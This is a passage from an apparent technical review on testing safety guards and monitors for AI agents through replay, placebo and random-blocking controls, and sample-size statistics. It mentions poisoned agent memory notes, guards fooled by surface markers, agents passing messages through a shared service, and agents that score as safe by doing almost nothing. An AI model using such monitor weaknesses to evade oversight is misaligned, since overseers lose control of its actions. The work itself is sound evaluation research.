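The conversation and the environment have to match. If the tester deletes a bad payment from the conversation but leaves the money missing from the account, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen.

### Checking the restored state

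A restoration can be wrong even when every saved file is correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose simulated tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and ran a fixed program from there in place of a language model. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

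The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the original. They would have missed the error if they had compared the copies only with one another, or compared only the final grades, which were the same in every case. They did not test whether such differences change what a language-model agent does.

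If the intervention and the placebo start from the same flawed copy, the comparison between them is still fair, but the result applies to a slightly different run from the recorded one. A tester who wants to know what the guard did in the recorded run also needs to compare that run with an unedited replay.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

If a developer collects runs that ended in harm, repeats them with a guard and counts how many now end safely, the count will overstate the guard's effect, because some of those runs would have ended safely on a second try without it.

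Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much outcomes change without any correction. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting each task from the beginning up to three times, with no information about the failure, produced a success in 6.90% of cases. When they repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. At most 64 of the 600 original runs had succeeded, so many of the successes were probably partly luck.

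One rerun succeeded without fixing the problem. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the agents could not get the weather data from the pages they opened. In the rerun they answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted that answer.

SymTrace, the replay system that Luan and colleagues built, keeps the early part of a run fixed. It records every reply from a model or tool, restarts the software and feeds it the recorded replies up to a chosen step. If the software makes a request that differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. After the chosen step, the software calls live models and tools again. Replays reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. The improvement was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded events, and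 about 26 points when it reused nine or more.

With this system, one repair instruction at a step that showed symptoms of failure fixed 20.15% of the failed runs. An intervention at a random step, without information about the symptoms, fixed 3.73%, so replaying alone does not explain the improvement. But the two interventions differed in both the step and the instruction, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the advice.

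Some scoring rules can count a chance success as an effect of the intervention. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success. Suppose an agent recovers by chance in 10% of replays. With five replacements that have no effect, the chance of at least one success would be 41%, and it would rise with more attempts. Averaging the success rate across attempts and subtracting the placebo success rate avoids this problem.

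### ReplayRCA and OpsWorld

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the placebo in its score. In this benchmark, a language model receives a failed run and must correct the decisive mistake with a single replacement action. The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, with orders, refunds, stock and email. In one type of task, a worker agent has to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It must find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with another who has a similar name. A program compares the final state with the correct one, down to the cent, so no language model judges the result.

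The tools in OpsWorld always return the same reply in the same state. To restore a run, the software executes the recorded actions again from the start and checks that every reply matches the recording byte for byte. The score for a replacement is:

causal repair = mean success after the replacement − mean success after the original action

Each mean covers five continuations by the same worker from the same step. The software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model cannot pass advice to the worker. The score therefore measures the effect of the action itself. To test a guard that explains its refusals, a developer would have to keep the explanation in the replay.

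Canale and Soulis began with 143 candidate runs, of which 65 were successes and 78 were failures. The failures were on tasks that the worker had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. They restored each run to just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and replayed the worker's own action five times. They kept a failed run if at most 20% of its replays succeeded and a successful run if at least 80% did, which left 62 failures and 41 successes.

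This calibration removed 24 of the 65 successes because the worker could not repeat them reliably. It makes the effect of a correction easier to measure, but it also removes runs that could have either succeeded or failed, which a guard in real use would have to handle too.

### When an intervention does harm

In one of the 62 failures, the worker issued a series of refunds and then emailed the customer. The refunds were correct, and the run failed only because the email was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed different corrections.

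| Model | Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Sends a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Looks up an order | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Looks up a different order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refunds €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

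Gemini's replacement turned a correct refund into a wrong one that the worker could not reverse, so no continuation could succeed. The placebo shows that the replacement did harm, because the worker would have succeeded in three of five continuations if left alone. Without the placebo, 0/5 would look like a correction that failed to help.

The placebo result also depends on the step. At step 42, the original refund went through and the worker then wrote the email from scratch, apparently getting it right three times. At step 43, the placebo sent the faulty email again, and the worker recovered only once. Using the step 43 result as the baseline for both steps would have made the harm at step 42 look like 20 points instead of 60.

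With five continuations on each side, a single changed outcome moves the score by 20 points, so the result for one intervention is rough. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures a second time, its score on each item changed by an average of 21 points, but its overall score changed by only 3.5 points.

### What the placebo removes

Canale and Soulis also restored each failed run at a random step and replayed the worker's own action there. The worker succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations although nothing had been corrected. The causal repair was −0.6 points, and it should be zero apart from chance because both halves of the formula use the same action.

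The 27.7% is much higher than the 3.5% average success rate of the same failed runs during calibration. Calibration restarted each run just before its first irreversible action, when the worker had probably already gathered its information. A random step can come earlier, when the worker still has time to look things up again.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models tested, at +51.3 points. The worker succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok's corrections, and subtracting the placebo success rate removed only 4.5 points. The same subtraction removed 11.6 points from Claude Fable 5.1, which tended to choose steps where the worker was more likely to recover by itself. Fable ranks above Claude Opus 5.5 on raw success (47.7% against 45.5%) but below it on causal repair (+36.1 against +42.9), although the difference in causal repair could be due to chance.

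Scoring the models by whether they found the "right" step would also have changed their ranking. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the same step as the other models, but it ranked eighth on causal repair. A run can have more than one good place to intervene. If a worker skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, a guard could make it read the policy or correct the refund. Causal repair gives credit for either, so it measures whether an intervention works but not where the failure began.

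### Supervising a run in progress

In a second test, the models acted as runtime guards. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor received the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, at most once per run, replace it, and it had no information about how the run would end. As in tests of stop-only guards, the steps up to the intervention came from the recording, but the worker then continued live.

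The test used the 62 failures and 25 of the successes. A run in which the supervisor intervened scores its causal repair minus 5 points, and a run without an intervention scores zero. The net score is the average over all 87 runs.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59/62 | +45.5 | 2/25 | +29.1 |
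| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62/62 | +43.5 | 3/25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61/62 | +35.5 | 1/25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62/62 | +32.9 | 8/25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62/62 | +30.6 | 3/25 | +18.1 |

Miss rates would be a misleading measure of these supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed three, yet Gemini's interventions helped much more. A run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so a supervisor could intervene somewhere in a failing run without finding the mistake or being able to correct it.

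False alarms did almost no damage here, changing the success rate on the 25 good runs by at most 0.8 points, or one continuation in 125. Most of them replaced the worker's refund or email with another one, and the worker still completed the task. A guard that blocks a legitimate payment until a manager is available could do far more harm. The 5-point penalty represents such harm, but its size is an assumption. The five supervisors rank in the same order with a penalty of 0, 10 or 20 points.

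A supervisor could have scored well by recognising which model was doing the work, because every failing run came from one of three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 successes came from Qwen 3.8 Flash. To check for this, Canale and Soulis added six more successes by the weaker workers. Supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker workers' successes and 18% of Qwen's, whereas this shortcut would have produced a higher rate for the weaker workers.

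### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the same 62 failures from the finished runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it read the finished runs and +30.6 when it supervised, a drop of 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23). The other three showed no clear difference.

A supervisor has less information because it cannot read the rest of the run or see that the run fails. It can also intervene only before irreversible actions, but this probably explains little of Sol's drop, because Sol named an irreversible action in 90% of its valid diagnoses even without this restriction.

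Sol's timing and choice of action are more likely explanations. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker look something up instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to step in early, intervening in 40% of the runs before the step it had named in its diagnosis. After an early lookup, the worker can still make the same mistake later, when Sol has already used its only intervention.

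A developer who chooses a monitor because it explains past failures well could therefore pick one that is poor at preventing failures. The evidence comes from one model out of four, in one environment, under a rule that allows a single intervention.

### Honest mistakes by small models

The workers in OpsWorld make honest mistakes and do not try to get around a correction. But if a guard replaced a payment with a question, an agent determined to send the money could propose the payment again at the next step. A single intervention might then achieve little, even if the supervisor chose it well.

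All the workers were small models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which succeeds more often. In 210 first attempts, they found three systematic failures, but they rejected all three during calibration because the worker usually succeeded on replay. As agents improve, finding failures that repeat reliably enough for this method takes many more runs. A developer studying rare but severe harm would face the same problem.

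The rankings are also uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 pairwise differences between diagnosing models remained significant, and only 3 of the 10 between supervisors did. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting in the main diagnosis test, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points at the highest setting.

### Other comparisons from the same starting point

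A placebo keeps the original action, but a tester can also let the agent choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this to find the step that caused a failure. The software keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the agent redo the decision at one step, and lets it continue from there many times.

Suppose the invoice agent decides at step 3 to trust a fraudulent account, and would make that mistake in 40% of attempts. Letting it decide again at step 3 lowers the harm rate from 100% to 40%. Restarting at step 1 has the same effect, because the agent then makes the step 3 decision again. Restarting at step 4, the payment, leaves the rate at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still has a measurable effect. This is the last point at which a guard could have helped by asking the agent to think again.

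Dividing the credit is harder when two decisions cause harm together. Suppose harm occurs only if both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of new attempts. Redrawing both lowers the harm rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redrawing either one while the other stays wrong lowers it by 70 points, so the separate effects add up to 140 points, more than the total effect. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each decision's contribution over both orders of redrawing them and gives each 45.5 points. In a synthetic test with a total effect of 91 points, Shah estimated 44 and 45. The same method could divide the credit between two interventions in one run, but Shah validated it only on synthetic models with known answers.

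Replay can also test a change to an agent's memory. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that an agent saves from earlier tasks, which may contain harmful instructions. The researchers restore a run to just before the agent would read such a note, then continue it twice, once with the original note and once with the instructions removed. They record attack success and task completion separately to show whether the note makes attacks more likely, interferes with useful work, or both.

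A single pair of continuations can still make a harmless note look responsible for an attack. If the attack succeeds 30% of the time with either version, it will succeed with the original and fail with the edited one in 21% of pairs. Chen and colleagues mention repeating the pairs as a way to account for this variation.

*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to train a guard that supervises data-analysis agents and looks for results that are no longer valid, such as a profit figure calculated before the user corrected a cost. To create training data, the researchers insert an error into a clean run, replay it and have a model repair it. They keep the example if execution confirms that the error damaged the analysis and that the repair restored it. Harmless insertions become examples of when not to intervene.

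*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of long agent runs that includes alternative interventions at branch points. For any such branch, it matters whether someone ran it or only estimated its outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe AgentLocate, a tool whose judge estimates from the log what a correction would have changed, but does not execute the correction. Such an estimate can be useful, but it includes the judge's errors and should not be averaged with results from executed replays.

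A replay can also end without a clear result, for instance when a tool crashes. Asif and colleagues classify such runs as "indeterminate", and Chen and colleagues mark the result as unknown. Counting a crash as "no harm" would make an intervention that crashes the agent look effective.

### What a tester cannot restore

The placebo repeats the action that the guard tried to stop. If the payment tool is real, five placebo continuations could send the money five more times. Replay therefore needs a sandbox or simulated tools. Shah explicitly excludes real tools with side effects.

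Outside services can respond differently when a run is replayed. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia answered a request normally the first time but returned a "too many requests" error on replay. A tester can supply recorded replies instead, but these only fit the agent's original requests, and the agent may make new ones after an intervention. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for requests that match no recording.

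Time is another problem, because login tokens expire, prices change and approvals lapse. OpsWorld avoids this by giving every worker the same date, 1 September 2026. A tester can set the clock inside a sandbox, but an outside server still uses its own clock.

Restoring one agent to an earlier state does not reset the people and other agents it has contacted. If the invoice agent has emailed a supplier, the supplier will still remember the message after the agent's files are restored. In OpenAI's July incident, agents left notes for one another in a shared package service, so restoring one agent's container would not have removed what it had told the others. The tester would have to restore every agent and every shared service together. Even then, the other agents might behave differently in each continuation, which would add noise to the comparison.

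The model may also have changed, because providers update or withdraw hosted models. Even an unchanged model can respond differently, so Shah recommends measuring how often a replayed model repeats its recorded actions. Shah reports that a local model with a fixed random seed can repeat them exactly. With a hosted model, the tester should run the placebo at the same time as the intervention, because if the old recording is used as the baseline, a change in the model could look like an effect of the guard.

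## Does a guard reduce harm for the reason its designers give?

Replaying a run with and without an intervention can show that the intervention helped, but not why. A guard that interrupted an agent at arbitrary moments could also reduce harm, though designers usually credit the monitor's judgement. After a refusal, the agent might become more cautious, run out of steps before it reaches the dangerous part, or give up. An invoice agent that gives up, for example, avoids paying fraudulent invoices because it stops paying all invoices.

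Refusals credited to a guard may also come from the agent's own model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals. The guard accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on what it could read.

Harm can also seem to disappear only because the test broke, as with crashed replays. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which no request got through and ordinary scoring reported an attack success rate of 0%.

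Testers can separate these explanations with four controls:

| Control | What the tester changes | What it means if harm stays as low as with the normal guard |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocking | The guard blocks as often as before, but at random | The monitor's choice of actions adds little |
| Corrupted feedback | The guard gives a wrong or empty explanation | The explanation adds little |
| Verified feedback | A checked result replaces the monitor's forecast | Better forecasts would add little |
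| Component removal | One part of the guard is off | The other parts cover for it, or the test never needed it |

### Blocking at random

A guard may prevent more harm only because it interrupts the agent more. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a guard for household robots that cut unsafe behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and by 94% in its strictest setting, which halts the agent. The agent also completed fewer tasks in the strictest setting.

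Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, calculated how much of a monitor's benefit random interruption would have produced. The agents answered questions using simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. The monitor withheld an answer if the agent's tool calls had failed twice, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers and lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have given:

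wrong answers = 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

About 19 of the 23 percentage points by which the monitor reduced wrong answers came from answering fewer questions, and only about 4 came from choosing which answers to withhold. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor lowered wrong answers to 31.3%, but withholding answers at random would have lowered them to 24.7%.

Even the 4 points depended on a crude scoring rule that checked whether the answer contained words from the task description. Gurram rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with a program that worked out what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of the tasks that the program could check. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of these wrongly, compared with about 130 expected in a random choice of 186 tasks. Two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of labels, so the monitor may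 be no worse than chance, but there is no reason to think from this result that it is better.

This calculation works for a monitor that withholds a final answer, but a steering guard needs a live control because the agent continues after each refusal. The control guard would refuse randomly chosen actions as often as the real guard does, at similar points in the run and with the same message. The tester also has to decide how closely to match the kinds of action refused. If the real guard refuses mostly payments and the control refuses mostly file searches, the control will look too weak. But if the control also refuses mostly payments, it already includes part of the monitor's judgement, that payments are riskier than searches, and the comparison measures only how well the monitor distinguishes between payments.

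A statistical guarantee does not replace this control. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a guard can meet a certified limit on its miss rate by blocking every action.

### Changes that arrive with the guard

Installing a guard can change other parts of the test. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of a hotel market, in which one agent sells a room to another. Their guard blocked questions about the buyer's budget and similar private information, and stopped the seller from forcing optional extras into the basic price. In the first version of the test, the guard appeared to raise the combined gain of buyer and seller for all three model sizes.

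However, the guarded seller also filled in a different offer form, and the buyer could accept or decline each extra separately instead of the whole package. When Zhu and Chang used the same form and buying procedure with and without the guard, most of the benefit disappeared for the two smaller models.

| Model size | Guard's effect in the first test | Effect with the same form and procedure |
|---|---|---|
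| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

They call the original result invalid but do not conclude that the guard is useless. In the corrected test, the guard's effect differs between models, and each comparison uses one conversation per buyer.

Feedback needs a similar control. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares real feedback with a placebo that has the same template, number of rounds and length of history, but randomly reassigned content. If the placebo works as well, the model may be benefiting only from more attempts. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models repairing their own code, no kind of feedback did better than fresh attempts without feedback when both had the same budget.

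### Predictions as advice or as a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao and colleagues) used two environments to apply several of these controls to guards that predict an action's consequences. HarnessAudit has agents do digital office work under rules about which tools and data they may use, and scores safety adherence and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench has agents do household tasks in a simulator and measures how often they finish a task safely.

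The agents worked in three settings. In the first, they had no predictions and only the environment's own restrictions applied. In the second, an agent could ask a predictor what a planned action would lead to and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a guard used predictions to check each eligible action before it ran. If the predicted risk was too high, the guard blocked the action and checked whatever the agent proposed instead. The predictor was normally the same model as the agent.

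The results on HarnessAudit were:

| Agent | Adherence: no prediction | Advice | Gate | Completion: no prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

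The gate raised safety adherence for all four agents, though with different tradeoffs. For GPT-5.6-Terra, adherence rose by 5.78 points and completion fell by 4.66.

Advice was less useful, and it lowered Qwen's adherence by 3.41 points. Adherence also fell, by 4.8 and 5.9 points, when Qwen received advice from two other models, so the drop is probably not chance. One possible reason is that agents took a forecast of no risk as permission. In one trace, an agent drafted a compliance report and then consulted the predictor. The predictor found no violation and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

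In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini finished safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's from 28.3% to 21.2%. Smaller differences in these tasks are hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, even though it never requested a prediction. That fall must be due to chance or to the presence of an unused tool.

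The gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as many on IS-Bench.

### When the predictions are wrong

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the gate's predictions on HarnessAudit in five ways. In the first four, they kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky but removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or substituted filler of about the same length. These four changes therefore test only the value of the explanation. The fifth, full inversion, reversed the judgement as well, so the gate blocked actions the predictor had labelled safe and allowed those it had labelled dangerous.

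The table gives adherence first and completion second. The last row is for predictions that the researchers had verified in a sandbox.

| Predictions | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal gate | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Full inversion | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Verified | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

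Qwen's adherence was 88.6 when unrelated text replaced the explanation, higher than with the real explanation. The gate's safety benefit for Qwen therefore did not depend on a useful explanation. But completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9, perhaps because the unrelated text did not identify what needed fixing. GLM showed the same pattern when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. Gemini did worse on both measures in those conditions, which suggests it was using the explanations.

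Full inversion gave the highest adherence, so this guard would rank first on adherence scores alone, but the agents completed very little. Most steps in office work are harmless, so a gate that blocks apparently safe actions stops nearly everything, and agents that do almost nothing break few rules.

None of these conditions is a random-blocking control. Full inversion probably blocks far more often than the normal gate, and the other corruptions keep the real judgement. We therefore don't know how much of Qwen's 8.3-point gain under the normal gate came from the predictor choosing the right actions to block. Completion fell by only 1.2 points, so the gate probably didn't work mainly by preventing the agent from finishing, but frequent refusals could still have made the agent more careful.

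### When the predictions are right

For the verified predictions, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. The gate and the agent then received the observed outcome instead of a forecast.

If poor forecasts limited the guard, this should have helped. It did for Gemini, whose adherence rose by 10 points with no loss of completed work. For Qwen and GLM, adherence was slightly lower than with ordinary predictions, but the differences are too small to mean much. Three sets of Qwen runs without predictions scored between 76.8 and 78.8 on adherence.

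Violations continued with all three models. Zhao and colleagues take this, together with the gains under corrupted predictions, as evidence that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions. The continuing violations are weak evidence for that view because the sandbox tested one action at a time, and a harmless action can prepare for a later violation, as when an agent copies private data into a draft and then publishes it. Gemini's results are also evidence against the view, since it did better with verified predictions and worse with corrupted explanations.

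In one household run with ordinary predictions, the agent followed the advice and the guard still failed. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate let it through with the strip still on. A test that recorded only whether the agent obeyed the feedback would have missed the predictor's error in its second judgement.

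### Removing one part at a time

A researcher can replace the agent with a script to test a guard's enforcement separately. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer that checks each operation against the agent's permissions, the limits of its task and rules about where data may go. In the main test, 33 tasks followed fixed plans that included forbidden actions. No model chose the actions, so a model's caution or refusals could not explain the results.

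Zhang ran the plans with the full system, with one part missing at a time, and with three simpler guards.

| Version | Tasks that stayed safe | Unauthorised effects ÷ all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 0/119 |
| Without approval at the point of access | 33 of 33 | 0/118 |
| Without separation of stored memory | 31 of 33 | 2/121 |
| Without limits on permissions passed to child agents | 32 of 33 | 1/120 |
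| Simple check around each tool | 13 of 33 | 20/29 |
| Check that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20/64 |
| Fixed rules for each type of tool | 13 of 33 | 20/29 |

Two of the parts each prevented something the rest of the system would have let through. Removing approval at the point of access caused no unauthorised effect, although one task no longer succeeded. The approval step may still be useful, because another part may have blocked the same actions or the tasks may not have included a case that only approval would stop. A tester could distinguish these explanations by removing two parts together and adding tasks aimed at the approval step.

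The last column can mislead because its denominator includes permitted effects. The guard that asks for confirmation and the simple check both let through 20 unauthorised effects. The confirmation guard looks better in that column (31% against 69%) only because it also let through more permitted effects (44 against 9).

Zhang says that the scripted plans test the system's enforcement, not a model's judgement, and that the results do not estimate risk in open use. The simpler guards lack parts of the system by design, so their scores are not evidence about commercial products. A script also does not respond to a refusal, whereas a real agent might look for another route. Zhang also ran a real model on four kinds of work. All 12 runs were safe, but they used one model and a small set of tasks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) likewise treats its component-removal tests as stronger evidence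 than its four runs with a real model.

Researchers can also use scripts to check whether a test can detect the benefit that designers claim. Zhu and Chang replaced their hotel seller with a program that forced unwanted extras on buyers, which one of their rules was meant to prevent. The guard raised the combined gain by 18.7. With a program that simply maximised profit, the same guard lowered it by 24.5, because that seller had already been offering the best combination of extras. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so measuring only their gain could not have shown which seller had the fault.

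### Does the reason matter if harm falls anyway?

A guard can protect people from harm whether it works through good judgement or by making the agent cautious. If paired runs on realistic tasks show much less harm and little lost work, a developer has good grounds to switch the guard on, even without knowing why it works. A crude mechanism can even have an advantage, because a guard that makes an agent pause before every payment gives the agent a chance to notice a new type of fraud even if the guard can't recognise it.

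The reason a guard reduces harm matters more when conditions change. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard on actions that were all safe. It blocked 74.45% of the actions whose records contained a particular text marker and 0.37% of those without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the researchers edited cues like this marker while leaving the action unchanged. These edits changed the guard's decisions more than reformatting alone did. If such a marker identifies the attacks in a test, the guard may miss real attacks that lack it.

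The reason a guard reduces harm also affects what a developer should pay for. If explanations improve neither an agent's safety nor its useful work, a cheaper guard that only blocks actions would be enough. If verified predictions help, as they did for Gemini, better forecasts are worth paying for, but they would have made no measurable difference for Qwen.

A developer doesn't need to know why a guard reduces harm as long as the agent, the tasks and the likely attacks stay close to those in the test. But developers often replace the models inside their agents. Gemini and Qwen responded differently to the same corrupted explanations, so a guard that works with one model may need testing again with the next.

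## How many runs does a safety claim need?

Suppose a guarded invoice agent completes 1,000 sandbox runs without causing harm. An agent that causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 runs, on average, would still have about a 37% chance of producing that result. The number of runs a developer needs depends on how rare the harm is, whether the runs are independent, and how closely the tasks match those in real use.

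### What a clean result rules out

If each run ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 1,000 clean runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of runs. A claim of under 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of under 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If one run ends in harm, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so a claim of under 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,700 runs.

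Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. If a harm rate is either still 1% or has fallen to 0.5%, 458 clean trials reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reduction takes about 4,600 clean trials, and 520 reduce the odds by only 23%. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with such requirements and found the tests large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

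Fewer trials are enough if each one provides more evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean trials at the 0.1% rate. However, the developer would need good estimates of both percentages. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence either way.

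### Intervals around a measured rate

If a test does find errors, the tester can calculate an interval around the measured rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler textbook interval, this interval does not shrink to zero width when a test finds no errors. The table shows it for the rates that Anthropic published for auto mode, with counts calculated from the percentages.

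| Test set | Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 9 misses in 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 57 misses in 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Real tool calls | 40 false alarms in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

Narrowing the interval for overeager actions to about 5 percentage points on either side would take about 220 cases. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for wrong labels or how Anthropic selected the cases.

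### Why most alarms can be false

A guard with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe and a monitor has auto mode's rates of 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is

(base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of all actions that are unsafe. The same monitor looks very different on a test set that is half unsafe:

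| | One million actions in use | Test set of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 100 | 500 |
| True alarms | 83 | 415 |
| Safe actions | 999,900 | 500 |
| False alarms | About 4,000 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 99.5% |

A test set that is half unsafe can still measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because each has its own denominator. But any score that mixes safe and unsafe cases, such as accuracy or F1, depends on the proportions in the test.

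Reducing misses would barely help here. Even a monitor that caught all 100 unsafe actions would be right in only 2.4% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about software that detects network break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), put the necessary rate at around 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300,000 safe actions with no false alarms.

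Whether 4,000 false alarms per million actions are tolerable depends on what happens after each alarm. Anthropic says that in auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. If a person had to spend five minutes on each alarm, finding the 83 real ones would take about 340 hours.

### Runs that are not independent

Repeated runs of similar tasks provide less information than the same number of runs of unrelated tasks. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether an automatic grader would reject agents' correct code if the grader lost its network connection. It rejected none of the 59 solutions that losing the connection could affect. If the solutions are independent, the upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%. But the solutions came from only 25 tasks. Treating tasks as the independent units gives an upper limit of 11.29% on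 the share of tasks with a rejection.

Neither limit rules out the 3% rate that interested Ding and colleagues. Ruling it out would have taken 99 independent solutions. Missing results mattered even more. The researchers could not evaluate another 13 solutions, and counting those as rejections raises the limit for solutions from 4.95% to 27.17%.

Synthetic tests have the same problem when a program produces many tasks from one template. A rough correction is

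effective runs = runs ÷ [1 + (runs per template − 1) × ICC]

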